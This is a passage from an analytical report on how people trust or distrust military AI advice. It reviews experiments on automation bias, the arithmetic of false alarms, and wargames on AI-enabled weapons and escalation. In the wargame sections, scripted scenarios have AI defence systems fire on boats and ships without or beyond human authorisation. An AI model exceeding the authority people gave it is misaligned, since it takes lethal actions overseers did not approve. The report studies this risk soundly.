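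Respondents in both versions read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's orders, and those in the automated version also read that it had confirmed the system was on. A real government would probably be less sure. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that doubt about whether the machine is on could weaken the threat, but leave the question to future research. It matters because a government that wrongly dismisses the threat as a bluff could set off a launch without anyone in Moscow deciding to launch.

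Uncertainty may also fade with use. Horowitz expects the relationship between AI and stability to change as people gain knowledge and experience of these systems. Whyte doubts that exposure alone will be enough, because it doesn't settle who is in command or who is responsible. The CSIS players made their choices in early 2023, three years before American forces used AI to help select targets in Iran. Officers who have worked with such a system probably know more about what it can do, but they have mostly seen it used against an enemy much weaker than the game's nuclear rival.

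## Whether people believe what the AI tells them

An officer can know exactly how reliable a warning system is and still misread its alarm. The chance that an alarm signals a real attack depends on the system's error rates and on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Fear can distort the officer's estimate of that prior likelihood.

### The arithmetic of an alarm

Suppose a system catches 95 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of quiet cases. When it raises an alarm, the chance of an attack is usually below 95 per cent, though it is easy to assume that it is 95 per cent.

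If 100 of 10,000 tense situations (1 per cent) were real attacks, the system would catch 95 of them and raise false alarms in 495 of the other 9,900. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16 per cent, would be real. If 2,000 of the situations (20 per cent) were attacks, the system would raise 1,900 real alarms and 400 false ones, so about 83 per cent of its alarms would be real.

Two leaders who trust the system equally can react differently to the same alarm if they started with different estimates of the chance of attack. Suppose both have the 60 per cent threshold of the calm leader in the earlier model. Before the alarm, one put the chance of attack at 1 per cent, while the other, who is frightened, put it at 20 per cent. The alarm raises the first leader's estimate to 16 per cent and the second's to 83 per cent, so only the second strikes. With this system, anyone whose starting estimate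 is above about 7 per cent will cross the threshold when the alarm sounds.

This reasoning uses invented numbers, and the experiments below did not measure how far fear raises a person's starting estimate. A starting estimate of 20 per cent is also not necessarily a mistake. If the enemy has just moved its missiles out of their bases, 1 per cent may be too low.

A leader can also count the alarm twice. Someone who calmly put the chance of an attack at 1 per cent may be frightened by the alarm and decide that the chance had been higher all along, perhaps 20 per cent. They then add the alarm as fresh evidence and arrive at 83 per cent, when it should have raised their original estimate only to 16 per cent.

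How likely an attack seems after an alarm also depends on how often the leader thinks the system raises false alarms. The next table shows this for different beliefs. The true rate is still 5 per cent.

| Believed rate of false alarms | Started at 1% | Started at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (too much trust) | 66% | 98% |
| 5% (correct) | 16% | 83% |
| 50% (too little trust) | 2% | 32% |

A calm leader who trusts the system too much can cross the threshold for striking first when a frightened leader who distrusts it does not. Because fear and trust can offset each other, knowing that a leader is frightened isn't enough to predict how they will respond to a warning.

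The system also provides evidence when it reports no attack. A frightened leader who understands the system and puts the chance of an attack at 20 per cent should then lower that estimate to just over 1 per cent. But over a long crisis, the system has many chances to be wrong. If it made one independent judgment a day, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month without any attack would be about 79 per cent.

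### What counts as too much trust

Automation bias means following a machine's advice despite having evidence that should have prompted doubt. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice more readily than the same advice from a person. Researchers can't observe either one directly, so they measure something simpler, which varies between studies.

Some researchers count how often people change their answer after hearing from an AI. Others count how often people accept advice the experimenters know to be wrong, or reject advice they know to be right. A third approach is to give two groups the same recommendation, tell one group it came from an AI and the other that it came from a human analyst, and compare how many people in each group act on it. People who ignore good advice from everyone look averse to algorithms on the second measure but not on the third.

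Automation bias can also lead people to do nothing. A crew that relies on its warning system may stop watching the radar because the system has raised no alarm. *What is Human in Judgment?* acknowledges that its experiment could not test for these errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. With an early-warning system, these errors may matter as much as obeying a false alarm.

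### Friend or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment, which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and used features such as the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with some of the features hidden and 10 or 7 seconds for each round.

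In most rounds they then received a suggestion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. The suggestions were correct or incorrect at random.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They did so most often for the human analyst when the adviser was fully tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in training, so they had no general preference for people or machines. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that participants may have expected an algorithm still in training to be better than an analyst still in training.

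People with some background in AI were more likely to change their answers on an AI's advice than people with very little or a lot. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it into one index. People at the bottom of the index changed their answers to follow the AI about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among those with somewhat more background and fell to 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. The estimate for the top of the index is based on few people, though, since only 25 participants got full marks on both quiz questions about AI.

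Switching answers is not always a mistake, either. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing, so many had good reason to listen to anyone who offered help. Among people who did badly in practice, the share of consequential switches that turned a wrong answer into a right one rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased, which is a better sign that experience matters.

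As expected, more confident people were less likely to change their answer when the AI advised it. People who got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for people who got none right. The description of the AI's testing made a substantial difference only to people who already trusted AI more than average, so telling a sceptic that a system has passed its tests may achieve little.

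#### The cadets

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets were less likely than the public to switch to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets did so 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. These figures include rounds in which the AI was right. In rounds in which it was wrong, the estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, adjusted for differences between the groups. The paper gives two inconsistent sets of figures for switching overall, 14 against 23 per cent in one place and 6.5 against 11.6 in another, but the cadets switched much less than the public in both.

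Cadets also responded sensibly to testing, switching nearly twice as often when the adviser was fully tested (8.5 per cent) as when it was still in training (4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference.

*What is Human in Judgment?* also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds, and concludes that aversion was much more common than automation bias. This figure is probably far too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in four of every nine, which would produce about 524 rounds with advice, and the analysis covers 516. Cadets counted as following the advice only if they switched to it, so a cadet who answered correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as having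 rejected good advice. About half the recommendations were correct, so 44.4 per cent of all rounds would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, although they had got 77 per cent of their practice rounds right. The paper acknowledges that its measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

The result on wrong advice doesn't have this problem, but its cause is uncertain. *What is Human in Judgment?* suggests that military education and training with AI made the cadets more careful. But once the analysis separated cadets from the public, neither background in AI nor practice scores predicted who followed wrong advice. People who choose West Point may differ from other students before they arrive. The cadets also took the survey three years after the public did, and by then language models had made it common knowledge that AI can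 give wrong answers that sound confident.

### Approving a strike

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested a decision with more at stake than identifying an aircraft in a picture. They built a detailed replica of a real AI decision-support system for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

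According to the University of Haifa's project page for *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants judged intelligence that either an AI or human analysts had provided about a target. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to the AI because it seemed objective or avoid it because of its limitations and doubts about who would be accountable.

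Participants in one study approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers rather than the AI. The difference was especially clear when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, notes that the researchers found no evidence of automation bias (relying too much on automated systems), which legal scholars often assume occurs in this setting. He also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

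When participants received more detailed information explaining the recommendation, the gap between AI and human analysts disappeared. According to the abstract, such explanations also led people to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully.

A reader who commented on the Schneier on Security post says that the explanation consisted of three pieces of source data and was included only in the second experiment. If so, the effect comes from comparing two experiments, which may have differed in other ways too. The same reader reports that people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. That would make this one of the very few studies to link an emotion and military AI in the same decision. But this account is second-hand, and the reader lists vengefulness alongside sex and political outlook, which suggests that the researchers measured it and did not induce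 it.

Soldiers may behave more carefully when researchers are watching. According to press reports, operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that identified more than 37,000 possible targets early in the Gaza war, approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. *What is Human in Judgment?* considers these early reports probably wrong, and attributes Lavender's use to the levels of certainty commanders had chosen to accept. Even if the reports were right, they wouldn't contradict the experiment, because a soldier may distrust a machine and still approve its targets quickly when the unit's procedures require it.

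#### Does an explanation make people safer?

An explanation is useful if it helps people tell good recommendations from bad ones. Closing the gap between AI and human analysts achieves less, because people may only be approving more of everything the AI proposes. To separate these effects, an experiment would need to include some wrong recommendations and test whether the explanation makes people reject more of them.

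*What is Human in Judgment?* cites research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. Features that make users verify the output themselves work better. Three pieces of source data could help a user do that, if the sources are independent of one another and the user has time to read them. If all three came from one faulty sensor, they would appear to confirm the output without providing any independent evidence.

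Distrust of individual recommendations may also do little to limit a campaign. Shereshevsky imagines human analysts who find 100 lawful targets a year and an AI that generates 50 a day. Suppose officers approve 90 per cent of the analysts' targets but only 30 per cent of the AI's. Strikes would still rise from 90 a year to almost 5,500. The approval rates are invented, and an army doesn't have to attack every target it approves, but destruction can increase greatly even when the approval rate falls.

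### Labels that made no difference

People sometimes ignore an AI, rather than trusting or distrusting it. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy to operate a remote gun. Each trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger carrying either a weapon or something harmless, such as a camera or a phone, approached friendly soldiers. The trainees were to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent.

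Some clips carried labels like those that image-recognition software puts on a screen, correct in some clips and wrong in others. Neither the correct nor the wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on whether the trainees made the right decision.

In one series of clips, the trainees made far more mistakes when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. They needed help there, but a correct label did not detectably reduce those mistakes. Dobos and colleagues think people may trust their own eyes more than an unfamiliar tool. They had also told the trainees at the start that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them entirely.

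The study was too small to rule out an effect from the labels. Even in its more precise model, a label could have raised the odds of a correct decision by roughly half without the result being statistically significant. The clips were also fairly clear. With a blurred picture or five strangers on the screen, a trainee would have less to go on and might start reading the labels.

### What senior officers say they trust

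Senior officers, unlike lieutenants and cadets, may advise on whether to start a war. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment, conducted in October 2023, with senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. In a conjoint experiment, people judge several invented options whose features vary at random, so the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters.

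The officers imagined a large war in which the US Army used a new AI-enabled technology against an equally strong adversary. Each officer rated their trust in nine versions of the technology, which differed in precision, autonomy, civilians killed, soldiers saved and five other features. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

Officers' trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and the AI shared control but 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. Trust was also lower under manual control than under shared control, so reducing the AI's role did not always raise trust. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no significant difference, although fear of falling behind might be expected to make officers more willing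 to rely on AI.

Civilian deaths affected trust most. Trust was 0.47 for systems that killed the most civilians, 0.31 lower than for those that killed two or fewer. This fits the Israeli result, but "trust" may cover two different judgments. Lushenko defines it as deciding to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. An officer who rejects a system that kills 2,000 civilians to save two soldiers may expect it to perform reliably but think using it would be wrong.

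Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the officers rated a technology used on a battlefield, not advice to a president. He argues that the same considerations probably apply at every level of war, and suggests that anyone who disagrees should repeat the survey with a strategic scenario. He also acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

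### Advice that agrees with the room

A European Leadership Network workshop, described in a February 2026 report, resembled a nuclear decision more closely. Participants, including former military advisers and behavioural scientists, worked in groups through a simulated nuclear crisis three times. The first round used ordinary intelligence and diplomacy. The second added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. The third kept these and added AI-based warnings about where bias might be entering the discussion.

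The participants described being reassured by the AI's output when it matched what their group expected. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one said. When the output contradicted the group, people were more likely to set it aside than to investigate it. Few groups recalled asking what the model assumed or how they would notice an error.

Believing only the alarms could be dangerous. For the system described earlier, an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 19 and an all-clear divides them by 19. If the system gives four independent readings in one crisis, two alarms and two all-clears, they cancel out. A leader who began by putting the chance of an attack at 1 per cent should still put it at 1 per cent, but one who believes the alarms and sets aside the all-clears will reach 78 per cent. That leader's trust in the system would look moderate to an observer, because the leader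 accepted half of its readings.

Selective trust can also make leaders complacent. Some participants worried that leaders might act more boldly than they otherwise would if an AI estimated a low risk of war. More often, participants expected leaders to assume the worst, because missing a real attack would be catastrophic. Leaders who responded to a false alarm could hope to defend their response as prudent, though that hope would be misplaced in a nuclear crisis.

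The workshop's evidence is qualitative. The report gives no count of how often groups accepted or dismissed the AI, and much of the evidence is what participants thought real leaders would do. Every group also played the rounds in the same order, so practice could explain some of the differences between rounds. Still, the workshop is the only one of these studies in which people had to fit an AI's output into an argument with colleagues, as a cabinet would.

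### Why the results differ

| Study | Who took part | What the researchers looked at | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Changing an answer after advice | 23% switched; AI and human advice had similar pull |
| *What is Human in Judgment?* | 236 cadets, 702 young adults | Accepting wrong AI advice | Cadets did so less than half as often |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli personnel | Approving strikes | Less approval with AI; explanations closed the gap |
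| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Correct decisions to shoot | No detectable effect of AI labels |
| Lushenko | US war-college officers | Stated trust | Fell most with civilian deaths |
| European Leadership Network | Workshop participants | Discussion in a simulated crisis | Groups welcomed AI that agreed with them |

The findings differ partly because the studies measured different things. The cadets' errors and the Israeli soldiers' reluctance can both be real, because someone who prefers a human analyst may still occasionally accept a wrong answer from an AI. The Israeli comparison also can't show whether a cautious soldier was right to refuse a given strike.

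How much of the evidence people can see for themselves probably explains more. The Australian trainees could watch the stranger and relied little on a label. Horowitz and Kahn's participants had only a few seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft, and they switched their answers more often in the harder rounds. Officers who approve a strike from a file may see only what the analyst or the AI provides, so the source matters a great deal until an explanation gives them something to check.

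The consequences of a mistake differ as well. Both the Israeli personnel and the war-college officers became more wary of AI as the expected harm to civilians rose. The stakes can't be the whole explanation, because in the robot experiments at the start of this report, random advice about whom to kill still made people less accurate. But the participants were not professional soldiers weighing civilian casualties, and nobody has compared the two tasks directly.

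### Why more trust isn't safer, and less isn't either

Trusting an automated system too much and trusting it too little have both killed people. In 2003, mistakes by the American Patriot air defence system contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and Horowitz and Kahn point out that the crews routinely relied on the automated settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* treats the Vincennes as the opposite case, in which a crew overrode correct data, though the crew misread the data more than they rejected it.

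*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends countering automation bias through training, design and organisational procedures. But training that only makes people more suspicious could do harm. If the starting chance of attack is 1 per cent, about five in six alarms from the system described above will be false, but someone who ignores every alarm will miss all the attacks the system catches.

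The effect of distrust also depends on what the AI recommends. In the Israeli experiments the AI proposed strikes, so distrust meant fewer strikes, which protects civilians. But in a nuclear crisis, if an AI reports that the missiles on the radar are a sensor fault, a leader who distrusts it may dismiss the best reason for waiting and fire. None of the experiments covered here tested whether people are as reluctant to accept an all-clear from an AI as they are to accept a target.

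### From a target to a war

Identifying a target is a small task with a right answer, and participants in the aircraft experiments learned within seconds how they were doing, at least in the five practice rounds. Leaders can't practise on real nuclear attacks, and there is almost no record of such attacks to check an early-warning system against. They would have to rely on descriptions such as "extensively tested". The cadets responded strongly to that phrase, which is reasonable if the system really has been extensively tested.

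A president also rarely sees the machine's output. An aide might say that "intelligence indicates" a coming attack without mentioning that software produced the assessment. Aversion to algorithms can't restrain a leader who doesn't know that one is involved. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg found that experts were less willing to use force after AI had analysed the intelligence, which suggests that a leader who does know would share some of that reluctance.

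How much people rely on the AI would depend on the harm that waiting could cause. The Israeli experiments varied the harm that a strike would do (C in the threshold model). A leader deciding whether to preempt must risk either that harm or the harm from being struck first (D), which may be just as large. Soldiers who hesitate to kill civilians on the basis of an AI's assessment might strike readily if the AI warned that their own city was about to be hit.

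Errors made lower in the chain of command are the most likely to carry over to a decision about war. A leader making that decision depends on hundreds of smaller identifications by people much like the cadets, and a mistaken identification of an aircraft can reach the leader as fact. It then becomes part of the leader's starting estimate, which the next alarm multiplies.

Given this arithmetic, the leader's staff could write down how likely they think an attack is, and why, before anyone looks at the machine's output. If their estimate rises after an alarm by more than the system's record justifies, they could at least see that something other than the evidence had raised it. Nobody seems to have tested this precaution.

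## Letting AI weapons fire, and responding when they err

A leader can ignore a warning from an AI. But if the leader has let an AI weapon fire by itself, people may learn what it decided only after someone is dead, and both governments then have to respond to an attack that nobody ordered.

In the wargame about the carrier group off Taiwan, 214 experts played senior officials who advise the American president. They advised first on the rules for the new AI defence system, and then on what to do after it had gone wrong. The sessions ran from August 2023 to November 2024 (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, 2024, *AI GONE AWRY Game*).

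### Rules for an untried weapon

Two details of the briefing varied at random. Some teams read that the system had assessed threats correctly in 70 to 85 per cent of tests, while others read that it had done so in 95 to 99 per cent. Some read that the crew had mostly trained on computers, while others read that the crew was well trained and that the system had passed evaluations under stress much like the crisis.

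The teams then chose as many of seven orders as they wanted. The orders ranged from allowing the commander to fire at nearby Chinese vessels with any suitable weapon to requiring the ships to hold fire at all costs. Three of them set the role of the AI, which could choose targets and fire, choose targets for a person to fire at, or do neither.

Lamparth and colleagues found that neither accuracy nor training had a detectable effect on the teams' choices. In an earlier version of their paper, with 107 players in 21 teams, they reported a hint that accuracy mattered but had too little data to confirm it. Even the full sample, with about 24 teams on each side of a comparison, is only large enough to reliably detect differences of about 40 percentage points or more, such as a rise from 30 to 70 per cent in the share of teams that allow automatic fire. The paper doesn't list how many human teams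 chose each order, though the data are public.

If the teams did ignore the accuracy figure, they may have had good reason. The scenario includes hundreds of incidents in three days. A system that judged 200 encounters independently, with 99 per cent accuracy, would get at least one wrong 87 per cent of the time. At 85 per cent accuracy, it would make about 30 mistakes. Some mistakes would be missed threats rather than attacks on harmless boats, but a team that feared even one wrongful shot could reasonably reject automatic fire at either accuracy. Accuracy should matter more to a team that wants a person to approve each shot, because an overworked crew is much more likely to catch one mistake than all 30.

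### After the misfire

In the second move, whatever the team recommended, an American destroyer in the AI system opens fire on the militia boats and kills many of the people aboard. People in China treat the dead as heroes and call on their government to punish the United States.

Some teams then read that Xi Jinping had said in a secret speech that the time was ripe to take Taiwan, and that China was asserting control over the sea and air around the island. Others read that China had condemned the attack and announced military exercises but also called for calm, and that its militia had moved away from the carrier group. This difference did affect the teams' choices.

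So the players seem to have responded more to China's apparent intentions than to the quality of the weapon. This fits the preemptive strike games, in which people's decisions depended largely on what they expected the other player to do. But a Chinese move to control Taiwan's airspace is also a much bigger development than a better-trained crew, so the comparison was uneven.

Lamparth and colleagues also report that teams were fairly consistent. Teams that acted aggressively in the first move also did so in the second 94 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for teams that began with de-escalatory choices. The second figure is less alarming than it may seem, because the researchers, who call their classification subjective, count 12 of the 14 options in the second move as aggressive, including defending one's forces and gathering foreign intelligence.

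Every team faced a misfire by a machine, so the game can't show whether people would have responded differently if a frightened sailor had fired. The game also didn't measure the players' emotions.

#### A person in the loop

Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, an article for Vox, describes a later session played from the Chinese side. In autumn 2025 he joined a group of congressional-style staffers and China specialists in Washington who played the vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission. The commander of a Chinese naval force wanted to switch on an AI system that linked the defences of all his ships. The system had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat.

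Keating's group switched the system on but required a person to give the final order to fire. All the other groups also kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. A few days later in the scenario, the system fired on an American ship anyway and killed some of its crew. American ships began patrolling with Taiwan's navy, and Chinese intelligence reported that President Trump was close to a formal alliance with Taiwan.

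The groups' caution fits the survey of war-college officers, who trusted systems under shared control more than fully autonomous ones. Their caution is weaker evidence of what a commander would do with missiles approaching, since the players were in a conference room. The organisers scripted the misfire, so it doesn't show that human approval fails to prevent accidents.

Real accidents show that keeping a human in the loop can fail to prevent mistakes. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, humans were in the loop when American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, but automation left the operators with a poor understanding of what the system was doing. A person who approves a shot because of a wrong label has followed the rule without preventing the mistake. The Chinese system in the game failed a stricter test, which Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the Pentagon's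 Defense Threat Reduction Agency, described to Keating. She said that, at a minimum, a system must not exceed the authority people have given it.

After the second Patriot accident, the American military effectively took the system offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq, a reasonable response to a weapon that was killing friendly forces. In the Taiwan crisis, though, switching off the AI would leave the carrier group less protected when the other side had most reason to want revenge. In the threshold model, this raises D, the loss from being struck first, and perhaps q, the chance of an attack. An error could therefore make a first strike more tempting to the side that made it, although no experiment has tested this.

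#### How the victims might see it

In both versions of the game, the players were on the side whose weapon had erred, but what happens next depends at least as much on the side that lost people.

Appraisal theory holds that anger requires someone to blame, so a government that believed a machine had malfunctioned might be less angry than one that thought an admiral had ordered the attack. But it could still blame the people who switched on an untested weapon in a crowded strait, or decide that the malfunction was a cover story. These are inferences from research on anger in general.

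In 1999, the United States accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, causing a diplomatic crisis but not a war. Keating points out that relations were friendlier then and China's military was much smaller. The case involved no AI, but it shows that a deadly mistake between nuclear powers need not lead to retaliation.

### When the loss is a machine

People respond differently when an attack destroys a machine but kills no one. In Lin-Greenberg's wargame, a missile from the fictional state of Katunia shoots down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. In some teams' scenario the aircraft was crewed, and all four people on board died. Only these teams planned military strikes.

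The drone teams did respond. One wanted to condemn Katunia at the United Nations, threaten sanctions and send fighters to escort later drones. Another moved its flights further from the border. Of the teams that lost a crew, one chose to hit a single missile site from friendly airspace and another picked military hangars, hoping to avoid casualties. Two of these teams would also have sent troops into Katunia to recover the bodies.

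Anger seems to have contributed to the difference. Two of the three teams that lost a crew said they wanted to punish Katunia, while no drone team did, and an army colonel said "the gloves are off". A participant quoted in *Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) said the interaction between states changes once you "put the body into it". In the threshold model, R, the value of punishing the enemy, is low when nobody has died.

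But the teams spent most of their time on practical questions, such as how to prevent another attack, whether the United States would look weak, and whether Katunia would hit back. In Lin-Greenberg's survey of 158 officers, they also chose harsher responses to the loss of a crewed aircraft than an uncrewed one even when the pilot survived, so deaths can't explain the whole difference. Officers may see an attack on a person as more serious whether or not the person dies.

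Governments have sometimes behaved the same way. In 2019 Iran shot down an American naval drone worth $130 million. President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been aboard, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. When North Korea shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 Americans, the United States mobilised large forces. These cases are fifty years apart and involve different enemies, so they illustrate the pattern but add little evidence for it.

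#### Why restraint invites more attacks

Another wargame run by Lin-Greenberg showed that leaders might be more willing to attack a rival's drones if they expect no retaliation. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) gives a real example. After Iran reportedly tried to shoot down a Predator in 2012, the United States sent what Lin-Greenberg called "some nasty diplomatic notes" and had F-22 fighters escort later flights. Iran kept harassing drones but, by his account, had not tried to shoot down a crewed aircraft.

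NATO countries make the same distinction. According to MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, they typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their territory. When three Russian fighter jets flew into Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down.

The side with drones also takes more risks. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk by Lin-Greenberg, calls this a moral hazard because leaders start more confrontations when they have no crew to lose. Lin-Greenberg expects conflicts to become more frequent but generally less intense.

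Whether replacing crewed aircraft with drones makes war less likely depends on how much more often drones are shot down. Suppose one in five shootdowns of a crewed aircraft leads to wider fighting, but only one in fifty shootdowns of a drone does. Drones then reduce the danger only if they are shot down less than ten times as often as crewed aircraft. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have estimated the real ones.

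The side that shoots down a drone can also escalate. CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics* describes how Israel shot down an Iranian drone in Israeli airspace in 2018 and then attacked 12 targets in Syria that it linked to the drone. An Israeli jet crashed at the end of the mission. This case doesn't contradict Lin-Greenberg's finding, which is about how states respond to losing a drone, but it shows that the finding doesn't cover every way a drone incident can escalate.

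The drones in his wargame had remote human pilots. An AI-controlled drone has no crew either, so its loss should provoke a similarly mild response, but this is an inference. It is also not evidence that decision-makers would show restraint when an AI weapon kills people, and the militia boats in the Taiwan game were full of people.

### Automatic fire as a threat

Some strategists think a weapon that nobody can call back could deter an enemy. The side that switches it on can no longer back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who has thrown away the steering wheel, so an enemy who knows this has good reason to stay away.

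Like Patriot and Aegis, smart anti-ship mines and the navy's Close-In Weapon System can already fire without a person's approval, according to the Hoover Institution (2025). With a minefield, for example, the threat works because the side that laid it doesn't have to decide whether to sink a particular ship, and the ship's captain knows this.

Keating describes a scenario that Horowitz imagined in a 2019 paper. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of the island. With modern AI, he could have programmed his ships to fire on any Soviet vessel that tried to cross it. If Soviet leaders doubted that Kennedy would risk nuclear war over a freighter, an automatic system might have convinced them to turn their ships back.

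In the threshold model, a convincing automatic threat raises the enemy's C, the cost of attacking. The idea has some support from Schwartz and Horowitz's mixed results on nuclear threats and from the plans of vulnerable teams in the cyber and nuclear wargame, but neither comes from a conventional standoff like the blockade.

#### The objection from error

The machine must also avoid attacking harmless ships. Suppose automatic fire would cut the chance of a Soviet ship deliberately testing the blockade from 30 to 5 per cent. If the system also attacked 1 per cent of harmless ships and 50 such ships passed nearby, the chance of at least one wrongful attack would be about 40 per cent. Automatic fire would then make it more likely that someone died, even though it reduced challenges to the blockade.

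Errors also weaken the threat. A captain has a reason to turn back only if doing so keeps the ship safe. If the weapon might sink the ship anyway, the captain gains less by obeying, and the captain's government will raise q, its estimate of the chance that the other side attacks. That could make the government more likely to strike first, which the weapon was meant to prevent.

Ambiguous events make this worse. During the Cuban missile crisis, American depth charges hit the Soviet submarine B-59, which could not contact Moscow, and its captain nearly fired a nuclear torpedo. A person in that position has a family and can wonder whether war has really started. Someone would have to specify in advance how a machine should interpret depth charges and a loss of radio contact. A person might still fire, as this captain nearly did.

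#### What happened in RAND's game

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes an exploratory wargame in which players commanded AI and autonomous systems in a conventional conflict. The players set their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve and commitment, much as the argument for automatic threats would predict. The speed of those systems then led to inadvertent escalation.

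The two results are probably connected, because letting weapons fire automatically shows resolve but also removes the pause in which someone could call off an attack. An enemy may not notice this signal, since a ship set to fire automatically looks like any other until it shoots. RAND adds that machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis.

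RAND also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. Lin-Greenberg's results suggest why, since an attacker who kills a crew can expect a harsher response than one who destroys a machine. A government that replaced its crews with machines might therefore face more small attacks. It might then be tempted to restore deterrence by letting the machines fire automatically, which would combine the main dangers in both studies.

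RAND's lessons come from a single game, so they show that escalation can happen this way, but not how often it would. *Army of None*, by the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, draws a parallel with the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another until the Dow Jones index had lost nearly 9 per cent of its value within minutes. The index recovered in less than an hour. Two automated fleets could provoke each other into firing just as quickly, but nobody could reverse the sinking of a ship.

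### What Washington and Beijing have promised

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 20 November 2026).

*Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Bessent said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by SI (superintelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI), and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The first promise is stronger. Taken literally, it would rule out an air defence system that fires by itself at an incoming missile, which the second would probably allow. The second might also allow a destroyer to fire automatically on militia boats,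 since few navies would call that a major military action before it happened.

Neither promise is in writing. The agreement on military decisions appeared in no written statement released after the talks, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026). China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026), which is broader and vaguer and doesn't mention weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

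In September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the Chinese and US militaries agreed in writing to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to a published release that Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) summarises. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for handling incidents that involve AI, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports.

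Even a vague pledge of human involvement has some value, because it gives officers a reason to refuse automatic fire and makes an automatic threat harder to justify in public. But every group in Keating's session had already done what Bessent described, and in the scenario they still had to explain the deaths of an American crew. People were also involved in the Patriot accidents. To prevent those deaths, a rule would have had to specify what the operator must know and how much time they must have before approving a shot.

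Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander who ran a wargame on uncrewed systems for CNAS, told Breaking Defense that existing agreements on encounters at sea and in the air are inadequate for uncrewed systems or don't apply to them. Some require precautions that an uncrewed ship can't take, such as posting lookouts around the clock. Others cover only crewed vessels and aircraft.

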